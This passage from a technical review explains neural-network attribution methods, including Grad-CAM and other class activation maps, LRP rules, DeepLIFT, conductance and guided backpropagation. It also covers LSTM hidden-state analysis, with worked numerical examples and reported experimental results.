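The middle band is blank because cells can respond to pixels outside the area they lie over. The top five rows of cells lie over pixel rows 1–80, but their receptive fields reach down to row 170. If an animal's paw at row 150 activates a cell in the fifth row, HiResCAM credits that cell, and the software draws the highlighting around pixel row 72, the cell's centre. Blending between neighbouring cells extends the highlighting only as far as row 88.

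Other class activation maps have the same problem. *F-CAM* (2021) notes that common networks shrink the image by a factor of up to 32, so a heatmap for a 224×224 photograph may have only 7×7 cells. Each cell's receptive field is much larger than the patch of the photograph under it. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Araujo, Norris and Sim, 2019) derives formulas for receptive field size, and the accompanying *receptive field* library gives widths of 483 pixels for ResNet-50 and 1,027 for ResNet-101, both wider than the photograph.

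Luo and colleagues found that effective receptive fields are smaller than these widths, so the widths somewhat overstate the problem. Enlarging the heatmap would do little harm if each cell depended mainly on the pixels directly beneath it.

Zhang and Günther (2026), in *FAME*, tested whether cells depend mainly on the pixels beneath them. They chose one cell at a time and repeatedly adjusted the image to push that cell's activations towards zero. They counted the pixels that changed most as influencing the cell. In ResNet-101, some cells depended on a small area of a photograph, such as a bear's ear, while others depended on much of the bear's body and the background.

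The influential areas could also be off-centre. In the shallowest of three face recognition networks, cells depended mostly on nearby pixels, but in the two deeper networks, cells in the top row depended on the middle of the face. A heatmap from either deeper network could therefore mark an area near the top of the image when the evidence came from the nose.

Zhang and Günther conclude that heatmaps enlarged in this way are unreliable for deep networks. They support this with pictures but give no measurements of how far a typical cell's influential area is from its position. The pixels that most easily reduce an activation may also differ from those that produced it. Still, the pictures show that it is unsafe to assume a cell represents the patch beneath it.

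Researchers have tried several ways to improve the enlargement:

- **Bell-shaped spots.** *Extending Class Activation Mapping Using Gaussian Receptive Field* (2020) draws each cell as a spot as wide as its effective receptive field. This represents the uncertainty about position better, but a spot centred on its cell is still in the wrong place if the cell depends on pixels elsewhere.
- **Learned enlargement.** *F-CAM* trains extra layers to produce a full-size heatmap, using image statistics and assumptions about object size. This locates objects more accurately, but some of the added detail comes from those assumptions and not from the classifier. Eshghi and colleagues recommend that researchers report all outside information of this kind.
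- **Working directly on pixels.** FAME can also adjust the image to change a class score, which produces a heatmap without any enlargement. When Zhang and Günther removed the top 10% of pixels, performance fell more with FAME's ranking than with Grad-CAM's (0.43 versus 0.27 on their measure). At 50%, Grad-CAM was slightly ahead, at 2.26 versus 2.17. FAME also took almost six times as long on a set of face images.

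A network's structure can add patterns to its class activation maps. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), class activation maps for DeepLab have a checkerboard pattern even when the object is in one place. DeepLab's filters skip pixels at regular intervals, so its receptive fields have gaps.

### Maps that barely change with the class

If a network uses different evidence for two classes, their heatmaps should differ. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) tested this in *CASE* on four convolutional networks. For each network, they sampled 1,000 ImageNet validation images and kept those the network classified correctly. For each remaining image, they made heatmaps for the two most likely classes and measured how much the top 5% of pixels overlapped.

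A method passed if a statistical test showed that its median overlap was below 50% (p < 0.05). The table gives the p-values.

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.87 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.018 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 |
| Score-CAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Ablation-CAM | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| LayerCAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
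| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

Grad-CAM passed only on DenseNet, even though the 50% threshold is lenient. Two random selections of 5% of the pixels would overlap by about 5%. On the other hand, 5% of a 7×7 heatmap is only about two and a half cells, so for a network like ResNet-50 the test mostly measures whether the two heatmaps peak in the same place, as they often should in a photograph of a single animal.

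Heatmaps for two classes can overlap heavily without being wrong, because a network can use the same evidence for both classes. Zhang and colleagues found that some pairs of classes have very similar weights in the final layer. Grad-CAM's heatmaps for the blue grosbeak and the grandala are nearly identical for this reason.

The result also depends heavily on the layer. Williamson and colleagues first used DenseNet's last convolutional layer, then repeated the test with the normalisation layer just before the final pooling. Only Score-CAM and CASE still passed. They attribute the convolutional layer's better results to its having only a few active feature maps, which are selective. But in DenseNet-201 that layer adds only 32 of the 1,920 feature maps that reach the classifier, so its heatmaps omit most of the evidence. Heatmaps from the later layer are more complete, but with Grad-CAM they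 are also more alike.

CASE, their own method, removes evidence that a class shares with similar classes. It has four steps:

1. Find the three classes that the network most often confuses with the target class.
2. Average the gradients of those three class scores.
3. Subtract from the target's gradient the part that points in the same direction as that average.
4. Multiply the result by the activations, add up the feature maps and apply a ReLU.

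In the earlier example with two blue birds, the grosbeak's weights were 2 for the body and 1 for the wings, and the grandala's were 2 and 0. If the grandala is the only comparison class, CASE subtracts (2, 0) from (2, 1), leaving (0, 1). With both activations at 3, the body gets 0 and the wings get 3. The heatmap shows what distinguishes the grosbeak from the grandala, but it omits the body's contribution of 6 to the grosbeak's score of 9.

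CASE passed the overlap test on all four networks, as expected of a method designed to remove shared evidence. It was not clearly better at finding influential pixels. When Williamson and colleagues hid the top 5% of pixels, the drop in confidence didn't differ significantly between CASE and Grad-CAM on any of the networks. On VGG, confidence fell by 13.2 percentage points with CASE, 14.7 with Score-CAM and 15.4 with LayerCAM. CASE is therefore more useful for explaining why one class outscored another than for finding everything that raised a score.

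### Where Grad-CAM works well

As explained earlier, Grad-CAM produces the same heatmap as CAM and HiResCAM on many standard networks, so using one weight per feature map causes no error there. Grad-CAM matches HiResCAM whenever global average pooling follows the last convolutional layer, no matter how many layers come after the pooling, because those layers receive only each map's average. Bhavikatti and Stamp (2026), in *A Comparison of Malware Image Transformations Using Grad-CAM and Hybrid Learning Models*, turned malicious programs into images and classified them with MobileNetV2. Their network had a layer of 256 ReLU units between the pooling and the output, and the Grad-CAM and HiResCAM heatmaps differed negligibly. The pooling guarantees this agreement, so it isn't evidence that the heatmaps were faithful. With the extra ReLU layer, neither method is guaranteed to give exact contributions.

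Grad-CAM's broad heatmaps can also be an advantage when researchers use heatmaps to outline whole objects with networks trained only on image labels. Classifiers often rely on a small distinctive part of an object, so a method that spreads the highlighting beyond that part can produce a better outline. Draelos and Carin suggest Grad-CAM for this purpose but recommend against using it to explain predictions.

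A broad heatmap can be more faithful to the network than a narrow one. In *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026), Grad-CAM highlighted the whole hand and some of its surroundings, while Grad-CAM++ closely followed the fingers. On 200 test images, keeping only the highlighted region reduced the network's confidence by an average of 54% with Grad-CAM and 97% with Grad-CAM++.

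That comparison favours broad heatmaps, because they leave more of the image visible. But Grad-CAM also did better in deletion and insertion tests, which remove or restore pixels in order of importance. The network apparently used the whole hand, so the sharper heatmaps left out relevant parts of it. Each heatmap cell still covered 16×16 pixels, too coarse to show the boundaries between fingers.

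## Passing the output score back to the input

A class activation map stops at one layer, so users have to enlarge it and assume that each cell depends mainly on the pixels beneath it. Other methods start from the class score and pass importance back through every layer, using the activations from the forward pass, until each pixel or word has its own score. These methods differ in the rule they apply at each layer, and some popular rules give sharp, convincing maps that barely depend on the class.

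### Gradients and gradient × input

The simplest rule is backpropagation, which is also used to train networks. It starts with a signal of 1 at the class score. At each layer, it multiplies the signal by the weights and adds up what reaches each unit below. It also sets the signal to zero at every ReLU that output zero during the forward pass. The values at the input are the gradient of the class score with respect to the input.

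The small network from the first section has inputs p = 2 and q = 1. Its hidden units are ReLU(2p − q) = 3 and ReLU(p + 2q) = 4, and its score is 4 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 = 14. Both units are on, so the gradient is 4 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 8.5 for p and 4 × (−1) + 0.5 × 2 = −3 for q. Multiplying by the input values gives the contributions found earlier, 17 and −3, which sum to 14.

The sum is exact only because this network has no biases. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) describes a single ReLU with a weight of 1 and a bias of −10. When the input is 9.9, the unit is off and gradient × input is 0. Raising the input by 0.2 to 10.1 raises the output to just 0.1, but gradient × input now assigns an importance of 10.1 to the input and −10 to the bias.

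### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Sebastian Bach and colleagues published layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in 2015. It treats the class score as a total to divide up, called relevance. Each unit splits its relevance among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed to its sum:

relevance of unit j = sum over units k above of (zⱼₖ / sum over i of zᵢₖ) × relevance of k

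Here zⱼₖ is the activation of unit j times its weight to unit k. In the small network, the calculation runs as follows:

1. The hidden units contributed 12 and 2 to the score of 14, so they receive 12 and 2.
2. The first hidden unit's sum was 4 − 1 = 3. Input p receives 4/3 of 12, which is 16, and q receives −1/3 of 12, which is −4.
3. The second unit's sum was 2 + 2 = 4, so p and q receive 1 each.
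4. The totals are 17 for p and −3 for q, which again sum to 14.

These are the gradient × input values. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) proved that the two methods agree in networks of ReLU and max-pooling units if each sum includes the bias. A hidden unit's activation multiplies its relevance in one step and divides it in the next, so the activation cancels and only weights and input values remain.

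The basic rule, LRP-0, therefore adds nothing to gradient × input in such networks. Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, a chapter by developers of LRP, recommend it only for the very top layers, because it gives noisy maps in deep networks. They describe three main alternatives:

- LRP-ε adds a small number, ε, to the size of each denominator. If a unit's inputs contribute 10 and −9, LRP-0 multiplies its relevance by 10 and −9. With ε = 1, the factors are only 5 and −4.5, so units whose evidence nearly cancels pass on less.
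- LRP-γ multiplies the positive weights by 1 + γ before working out the shares.
- LRP-αβ shares relevance among the positive and negative contributions separately, multiplies the two sets of shares by α and −β, and requires α − β = 1. With α = 1 and β = 0, often called the z⁺ rule, it drops negative contributions altogether.

The table applies each rule to the hidden layer of the small network, with LRP-0 at the output.

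| Rule | p | q | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 17 | −3 | 14 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 1 | 12.8 | −2.2 | 10.6 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 14.7 | −0.7 | 14 |
| LRP-α2β1 | 26 | −10 | 16 |
| LRP-α1β0 | 13 | 1 | 14 |

With α1β0, q appears to have raised the score when it actually lowered it. With α2β1, the sum is too high because the rule doubles the second hidden unit's relevance, and that unit has no negative contributions to offset the doubling. *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks* (Gibaru and Nyiri, 2026) fixes this by using an ordinary split at such units, which would give 25 and −11 here.

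In practice, people use different rules for different layers. Samek and colleagues suggest LRP-ε for fully connected layers and LRP-γ or LRP-αβ for convolutional ones, with a special rule for pixels because pixel values can be negative. LSTM gates need another rule because they multiply signals instead of adding them.

### DeepLIFT

Gradient × input assigns zero importance to an input that matters because it switched a unit off. In the 2016 paper's example, a network receives x₁ = x₂ = −1, and the reference input is zero for both. A hidden ReLU's activation is 2 on the reference input but 0 on the actual input, and the network's output falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The inputs caused this fall, but the gradients for both are zero.

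DeepLIFT, the method that the paper introduced, explains the change from the reference. A hidden unit of ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ + 2) and an output of 0.1 + 0.2 × unit would produce the numbers above. The method then works like this:

1. Run both inputs through the network and record every activation twice.
2. Multiply each input's change by its weight. The unit's sum fell by 3, of which x₁ accounts for 1 and x₂ for 2.
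3. At the ReLU, divide the change in output by the change in the sum. This gives −2 / −3 = 2/3, which takes the place of the gradient.
4. Multiply by the remaining weight, 0.2. Input x₁ contributed −0.13 and x₂ contributed −0.27, which sum to the fall of 0.4.

For the ReLU with a bias of −10, DeepLIFT with a reference of zero gives the input a score of 0 when its value is 9.9 and 0.1 when its value is 10.1, so the sudden jump disappears.

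Shrikumar and colleagues also ran a test in 2016 with planted features, so the correct answer was known. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish DNA sequences containing both GATA and CAGATG from those containing only one of them. In the sequence they show, DeepLIFT gave high scores to both patterns, while gradient × input missed GATA. One sequence can't establish how often this happens.

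Step 3, the "Rescale" rule, can still give a score of zero to an input that affects the output. Suppose a network computes the smaller of two inputs, 5 and 3, as 5 − ReLU(5 − 3). With a reference of zero, the Rescale rule gives the first input a score of 5 − 5 = 0 and the second a score of 3. The 2017 version of DeepLIFT therefore added a second rule, RevealCancel, which handles positive and negative changes separately. It averages the effect of adding the positive changes before and after the negative ones, and gives each input in this example a score of 1.5.

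### Choosing the reference input

The choice of reference can reverse the ranking of input features. The table shows the results of applying DeepLIFT's Rescale rule to the same small network and input (p = 2, q = 1) with two references. The second reference could be the average over a dataset.

| Reference | Score on the reference | Contribution of p | Contribution of q |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0, q = 0 | 0 | 17 | −3 |
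| p = 1.5, q = 3 | 3.75 | 4.25 | 6 |

The input q lowered the score compared with zero. Compared with the average, q is the more important input and raised the score, because it counts against the class overall and this example has less of it than usual. Both answers are correct because they explain different changes in the score, one of 14 and the other of 10.25.

For DNA, a reference of zeros doesn't correspond to any sequence. Suppose a filter's weights at one position are 5 for A, C and G and 7 for T. With a reference of zeros, an A contributes 5, even though every letter would contribute at least that much. If the reference is instead a quarter of each letter, the average contribution is 5.5, so the A contributes −0.5, which better reflects that A scores slightly below the average letter.

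Shrikumar and colleagues recommend choosing a reference input by asking what the analyst wants to measure differences against. In 2017 they used an all-black image for handwritten digits, and either typical letter frequencies or shuffled copies of each sequence for DNA. Averaging over several references makes the result depend less on any one of them.

An attribution is therefore hard to interpret if its reference is not stated. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists the reference as one of the hidden choices that commonly cause problems with DeepLIFT and integrated gradients, and includes a checklist for reporting such results.

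### Conductance

Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight line from the reference to the input, then multiplies the average by the change in each feature. Conductance, the part of this attribution that flows through one hidden unit, comes from splitting the calculation with the chain rule:

conductance of unit h for input i = (xᵢ − reference xᵢ) × average along the path of (∂score/∂h × ∂h/∂xᵢ)

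The total conductances of the units in any one layer sum to the difference between the score on the input and the score on the reference.

Averaging along the path helps when a score has levelled off. Suppose a hidden unit computes h = 2x, the score is h capped at 1, and x goes from 0 to 1. At x = 1 the score's gradient is zero, so gradient × activation gives the unit no credit. Along the path, the score's gradient with respect to h times h's gradient with respect to x is 1 × 2 = 2 for the first half and 0 for the second. The average is 1, so the unit gets credit for the whole score.

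*How Important Is a Neuron?* tested whether conductance picks out useful filters in GoogLeNet. It used four sets of five ImageNet classes, such as five dog breeds or five kinds of boat, with about 30 training and 20 test images per class. Each method ranked the filters, and a simple linear classifier then classified images into the five classes using only the few top-ranked filters. The table gives the classifier's overall accuracy (%).

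| Filters ranked by | 5 filters | 10 filters | 20 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 46.52 | 48.51 | 60.45 |
| Average gradient along the path | 48.50 | 62.23 | 72.50 |
| Gradient × activation | 56.94 | 76.01 | 84.39 |
| Conductance | 68.85 | 81.58 | 87.79 |

Conductance had a clear lead with five filters, and the lead shrank as the number of filters grew. But a filter can help a new classifier without having much effect on the original network's score. When filters were switched off one at a time instead, the drop in score had a correlation of 0.92 with gradient × activation and 0.79 with conductance. The paper argues that this test favours gradient × activation because removing a single filter resembles taking a gradient. That is reasonable, but it also makes gradient × activation the better choice for predicting the effect of removing one filter.

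The filters with high conductance together affected the prediction. Switching off an average of 3.7 of them, out of 5,484 filters, was enough to change the predicted class. Switching off the ten filters that ranked highest by average gradient changed the prediction for only 5 of 100 images.

Conductance was slow to compute at first. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) showed in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that a unit's total conductance equals integrated gradients calculated directly on the hidden layer, which standard software can do. They found that DeepLIFT was faster still and gave strong results, although it lacks some of conductance's theoretical guarantees.

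### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Raw gradients look noisy when drawn over a photograph. Deconvolution, which Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus introduced in 2013, and guided backpropagation, which followed in 2014, produce much cleaner pictures by changing the backward pass at each ReLU. Ordinary backpropagation passes the gradient through a ReLU if the unit was active in the forward pass. Deconvolution passes the backward signal if the signal itself is positive, and guided backpropagation passes it only if both conditions hold.

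| Unit's sum on the forward pass | Signal from above | Gradient passes | Deconvolution passes | Guided backpropagation passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| −3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| −3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, showed that the clean pictures guided backpropagation produces are largely copies of the input image. They proved that in a random network with one convolutional layer and enough filters, the method approximately returns the input, regardless of which class it is supposed to explain.

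Guided backpropagation combines the active filters using only positive signals. With many random filters, the differences between the active ones average out, leaving the input patch. For example, suppose a patch of two pixels has values (1, 0) and the filters are (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only the first two are active, because their weights point in roughly the same direction as the patch, and their average is exactly (1, 0). The gradient also keeps negative signals. If the signals reaching the two active filters are 1 and −1, the gradient is (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), which looks nothing like the patch.

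Small filters make the copy of the input sharper because few weights need to average out. In random networks, guided backpropagation gave a clearer picture with 64 convolutional filters than with 70,000 fully connected units. Deconvolution gave only noise until Nie and colleagues added max pooling. Max pooling mostly selects units that were on, so it makes deconvolution behave like guided backpropagation.

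Training changes the guided backpropagation map but doesn't make it specific to a class. Trained filters respond to edges and other patterns, so guided backpropagation restores those parts of the image and drops the rest. Nie and colleagues' theoretical argument is looser for trained networks because it relies on the weights into different units having similar distributions, but their experiments are more convincing. Over 10,000 images, switching between two random classes changed the gradient of a trained VGG-16 far more than it changed the other two maps. They also made a tiny alteration to an image of a panda that caused the network to label it a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, but the guided backpropagation map stayed almost the same.

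### LRP rules that lose the class

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that several LRP rules also produce nearly the same map for every class, but for a different reason. The α1β0 rule passes on only positive shares, and repeatedly mixing these shares evens out the differences the output layer introduced.

Suppose every layer has two units, and each unit passes 60% of its relevance to the unit directly below it and 40% to the other unit in that layer. All the relevance for the class "cat" starts in the left unit, and all the relevance for "dog" starts in the right unit.

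| Class | Start | After 1 layer | After 2 layers | After 3 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 100, 0 | 60, 40 | 52, 48 | 50.4, 49.6 |
| Dog | 0, 100 | 40, 60 | 48, 52 | 49.6, 50.4 |

After three layers, the two maps are almost identical. Sixt and colleagues proved that long chains of such non-negative steps converge this way under mild conditions. The later layers, which distinguish the classes, can then only rescale the map.

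Negative shares can keep the scores for different classes from becoming alike. Suppose each unit passes 150% of its score to the unit directly below it and −50% to the other unit in that layer. The scores for "cat" are then 150 and −50 after one layer, and 250 and −150 after two. The scores for "dog" are the same numbers in reverse order. The numbers grow with each layer, which is one reason maps with negative shares look noisier.

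Sixt and colleagues tested the rules on 200 images per network by starting the backward pass from random numbers and checking whether the results pointed in the same direction:

- **Affected:** α1β0, along with two methods that use the same rule, deep Taylor decomposition and Excitation BP. The common α2β1 rule also converged despite its negative shares, and α5β4 converged considerably on ResNet-50.
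- **Not affected:** LRP-0 and DeepLIFT. When Sixt and colleagues stopped DeepLIFT's positive and negative contributions from mixing, it converged too, which supports their explanation.

The paper doesn't report separate results for LRP-ε or LRP-γ. LRP-ε with a small ε stays close to LRP-0, so it should also remain specific to the class. LRP-γ approaches α1β0 as γ grows, so it probably becomes less specific to the class.

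Mixing the rules helps only partly. With LRP-0 in the fully connected layers of VGG-16 and LRP-αβ in the convolutional layers, changing the class could change the brightness of each region of the map, but not the details within it. Mixing didn't solve the problem on ResNet-50. Sixt and colleagues suggest that few people noticed the problem because most standard test images contain only one kind of object.

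Alexander Binder, one of LRP's creators, and colleagues later challenged part of the evidence against such methods, which came from tests that replace trained weights with random ones, starting from the output. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) summarises their argument that large activations tend to stay large after this randomisation and still contribute strongly, so it may be reasonable for a map to change little. Binder and colleagues also point out that these tests rank methods differently from tests that hide parts of the image.

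This is a fair objection to the randomisation test, but it doesn't explain why maps for two classes in the same trained network should match. Samek and colleagues concede that α1β0 tends to have "somewhat too low selectivity" on typical image classifiers. They still recommend it as a first choice for unfamiliar ReLU networks, partly because it has no settings to tune.

### Newer work on the rules

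Zheng and colleagues offer a single explanation for both failures. Guided backpropagation and α1β0 remove negative terms at every layer, which brings the result closer to the layer's activations and eventually to the image. They conclude that these maps show what information the network takes from the input, not how much each pixel added to the score. Their main theorem covers only random networks with one hidden layer, but it requires weaker assumptions about the weights than Nie and colleagues' proof.

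*Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework* (2026) puts LRP rules in a general mathematical form and separates those that preserve the total relevance from those that multiply it by a constant at each layer. A constant factor doesn't change the ranking of the inputs, but the error in the α2β1 example can, because it inflates only some units.

Gibaru and Nyiri derive the rules from a single optimisation problem, in which each rule corresponds to a different choice of shares. They also compared the rules on VGG-16. To measure faithfulness, they blurred patches of 200 photographs in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least, and calculated the difference between the two results. They also compared the maps for the two most likely classes on 50 more photographs.

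| Rule | Share of the score left to biases | Faithfulness | Rank correlation between two classes' maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 (gradient × input) | 92% | 0.053 | 0.76 |
| LRP-α1β0 | 16% | 0.431 | 1.00 |
| LRP-α2β1, corrected | 32% | 0.431 | 1.00 |
| Random ranking | – | −0.001 | – |

The rules that scored best on faithfulness ranked the pixels almost identically for both classes. This is possible because any map that covers the main object scores well on the blurring test. The α1β0 map can therefore accurately show where the network's evidence is in the image and still be useless for explaining why the network predicted one class over another. LRP-0 did little better than chance, but the test puts it at a disadvantage because its positive and negative values alternate from pixel to pixel and largely cancel when summed over a patch.

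These results don't carry over directly to newer convolutional networks. ConvNeXt-Tiny uses GELU, a smooth activation function, instead of ReLU, and its hidden values can be negative. In this network, LRP-0 no longer matched gradient × input (their rank correlation was 0.12) and was more faithful, scoring 0.216 versus 0.063. The ordinary α1β0 rule lost a median of 45% of the score at units with only negative contributions. The best rule, which scored 0.249, set α for each unit according to its activation, so more active units sent more of their relevance to positive contributions.

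## Reading importance from hidden states in recurrent networks

An analyst can match a recurrent network's hidden and cell states to the input at each time step. This takes only a forward pass, whereas LRP and DeepLIFT also need a backward pass. But a high value at one step may be due to an input from many steps earlier.

### Lining up single cells with the text

Each number in an LSTM's cell state has its own gates, and the number and its gates together make up one cell of the network. At each time step, the cell calculates:

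new cell state = forget gate × old cell state + input gate × new value

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux source code. They then coloured each character by one cell's value at that point. One cell was on only inside quotation marks. Others were on inside code comments, or rose as the indentation deepened. Another started high on each new line and fell with every character until the line break, so it tracked line length.

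Most cells had no role this easy to interpret. Karpathy estimated that about 5% were interpretable. Shickel and Rashidi point out that in higher layers, meaning tends to lie in groups of neurons rather than single ones.

Colouring the text shows when a cell is on, but not which input turned it on. Suppose a quotation cell processes the word "Yes" in quotation marks, followed by a full stop:

| Character | " | Y | e | s | " | . |
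|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget gate | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Input gate × new value | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Cell state | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The cell has the same activation at the three letters as at the opening quotation mark, but only the mark turned it on. Any other three letters would have given the same values. The cell's activation is 0 at the closing mark, although that mark changed the cell as much as the opening mark did. The line-length cell is misleading in a similar way, because it is near its lowest value at the end of a long line, where it should be most useful for predicting a line break.

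The gates show how long a cell can hold a value. Karpathy and colleagues counted how often each gate was above 0.9, or almost fully open. Some forget gates were above 0.9 nearly all the time, so those cells kept their values for long periods. But how long a cell keeps a value varies widely among gates above 0.9. If nothing new comes in, a forget gate of 0.9 leaves 35% of a value after 10 steps and less than 0.003% after 100, while a gate of 0.997 still leaves half of it after 230.

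The quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters. This was surprising because training passed gradients back through at most 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggest that the cell developed on shorter quotations and then worked on longer ones too.

Gate activation statistics don't identify what information a cell stores or which input it came from. *Visualisation and 'diagnostic classifiers' reveal how recurrent and recursive neural networks process hierarchical structure* (2017) calls such statistics "not easy to interpret", though they may indicate whether a cell acts mainly as a memory or mainly passes on its current input.

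### Matching patterns across examples

Looking through cells one at a time is slow, and it misses patterns that involve several cells. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, present a visual tool that starts from a phrase instead. It works on any of the vectors inside a recurrent network, and each number in the vector is one unit:

1. The user selects a phrase and a cutoff, such as 0.3.
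2. The tool lists the units that stay at or above the cutoff throughout the phrase. The user can also require them to be below it just before or after.
3. The tool searches a dataset for other stretches of text in which many of the same units stay on.
4. It ranks these by the number of shared units. If two are level, the one with fewer additional units on comes first.

For example, suppose units 3, 8 and 15 stay active during the selected phrase. A stretch with exactly those units active ranks above one with 3, 8, 15 and 20 active, which ranks above one with only 3 and 8 active.

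Strobelt and colleagues first tested the tool on an artificial language of nested brackets, where they knew what the network had to keep track of. When they selected the start of a fourth-level bracket, the tool found other text at the fourth level. They then tested it on a network trained to predict the next word in newspaper articles. When they selected "a very marked improvement", it returned only noun phrases, with different words.

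Strobelt and colleagues acknowledge that the matches alone "cannot confirm or deny" that the network distinguishes noun phrases from verb phrases. They therefore listed the active units for every noun phrase and verb phrase in an annotated dataset. When they plotted these lists in two dimensions, the two kinds of phrase separated.

Single units were rarely interpretable in networks trained on text or DNA, apart from a few that responded to quotation marks, brackets and commas. They were easier to interpret in a network trained on 219,000 chords from rock and pop songs. Some units turned on at the start of a common chord progression and stayed on until it resolved, even when its length varied.

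Matching can suggest what kind of input produces a pattern, but it doesn't show how much each word in a phrase contributed or whether the pattern affected the output. The cutoff also treats a unit at −0.9 as off, just like a unit at 0, even though a strongly negative value can affect the output as much as a strongly positive one.

### Ranking cells by their response

Hasani, Amini and colleagues (2018), in *Response Characterization for Auditing Cell Dynamics in Long Short-term Memory Networks*, rank cells by testing them in isolation. They take one cell from a trained network, keep its input and recurrent weights, and feed it two artificial signals: a step that jumps from 0 to 1 halfway through, and a sine wave. They expect cells with larger responses to contribute more to the network's output. The time a cell takes to settle after the jump also separates fast cells from slow ones.

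To check the ranking, they removed cells one at a time from four networks of 128 cells each:

- **Carbon dioxide levels and handwritten digits:** removing the cells with larger responses did more damage.
- **Share prices:** the pattern was weaker and came mostly from cells with unusually large responses.
- **Protein structure:** the damage was about the same whichever cell they removed.

Hasani and colleagues' summary figures suggest that their method rated the protein cells very differently from one another, although removing the cells showed almost no differences between them. The change in output after the jump varied almost as much among the protein cells (0.08 ± 0.54) as among the digit cells (−0.04 ± 0.58), and far more than among the carbon dioxide cells (0.01 ± 0.12). Hasani and colleagues nevertheless count the protein result as a success because, they say, the method had rated those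 cells as roughly equal.

One likely reason is that the test examines each cell in isolation. A cell can respond strongly to a sine wave but have an output weight close to zero, so it has little effect on the rest of the network. The test also ranks only cells, so the ranking can't show which sensor or time step mattered.

### Ranking units with a classifier

Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, looked for units that encode a property such as a word's part of speech. They trained a linear classifier to predict the property from each word's activations in LSTM translation and language models, then ranked the units by their absolute weights in the classifier, largest first. Some of the top units were very specific. For example, the ten words that most activated one unit were nine names of months and "presidential".

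For English parts of speech in a translation model, the classifier was 93.5% accurate with all the units. The table shows its accuracy with only some of them.

| Units kept | Other units set to zero (%) | Classifier retrained on these units (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 69.8 | 89.1 |
| Bottom 10% | 15.8 | 80.6 |

The first column of results shows that the classifier relied on the units it ranked highest, and the second shows that the lowest-ranked units held much of the same information. Even the 93.5% score is only 1.9 points above the 91.6% achieved by giving each word its most common part of speech, so the classifier may mostly be recognising words.

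Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, identify two problems with using a classifier to rank neurons. Testing a ranking with the same classifier that produced it confuses the quality of the ranking with the quality of the classifier. The approach also finds information that a model encodes, which they show is not the same as the information it uses.

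Dalvi and colleagues saw signs of the second problem in their own models. They also ranked each unit by its highest correlation with any unit in another network trained for the same task, on the idea that independently trained networks will all learn whatever matters most for the task. Removing the top 50 units in this correlation ranking (2.5% of the total) lowered translation quality by 15 to 20 points on BLEU, a 100-point scale, while removing the bottom 50 lowered it by only 0.5 points. Removing the units that ranked highest for parts of speech did less damage than removing the top units in the correlation ranking.

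Training several networks takes a lot of computation, so Dalvi and colleagues also tried ranking the units of a single network by the variance of their activations and by their distance from the mean. These rankings shared less than 10% of their top 50 units with the ranking based on several networks. Removing units by either statistic, from the highest value down or the lowest up, did less damage than following the ranking based on several networks. Simple statistics of a unit's activations therefore predicted its importance poorly, at least for translation.

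### DeepACTIF

The methods above rank cells or units, not input features. Hosp (2025), in *DeepACTIF*, uses simple statistics of activations to rank the input features themselves:

1. Run many sequences through a trained LSTM and record the activations of one layer at every time step.
2. Map these activations back to the input features.
3. Calculate the mean and standard deviation of each feature's activations over all sequences and time steps.
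4. Score each feature using the formula below, where ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

score = mean / (standard deviation + ε)

The idea is that important features produce strong, steady activations, while erratic activations are more likely to be noise. The method ranks features globally but does not score individual time steps.

Hosp tested the method on three datasets of eye movements, using LSTMs that estimate how far away a person is looking. Hosp compared it with other methods, including SHAP, which estimates Shapley values for the input features, and shuffling, which scrambles one feature at a time. For each method, Hosp retrained the network on the 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of features ranked highest and measured its error on a person whose data was not used in training. The table shows the average errors for some of the methods.

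| Ranking method | Top 10% of features | Top 40% of features |
|---|---|---|
| DeepACTIF, LSTM layer | 10.73 | 10.12 |
| DeepLIFT, random reference | 16.51 | 10.58 |
| Shuffling | 18.33 | 11.53 |
| DeepACTIF, input layer | 23.79 | 11.37 |
| SHAP, fastest setting | 24.62 | 11.33 |
| Integrated gradients, reference of zero | 26.56 | 15.66 |

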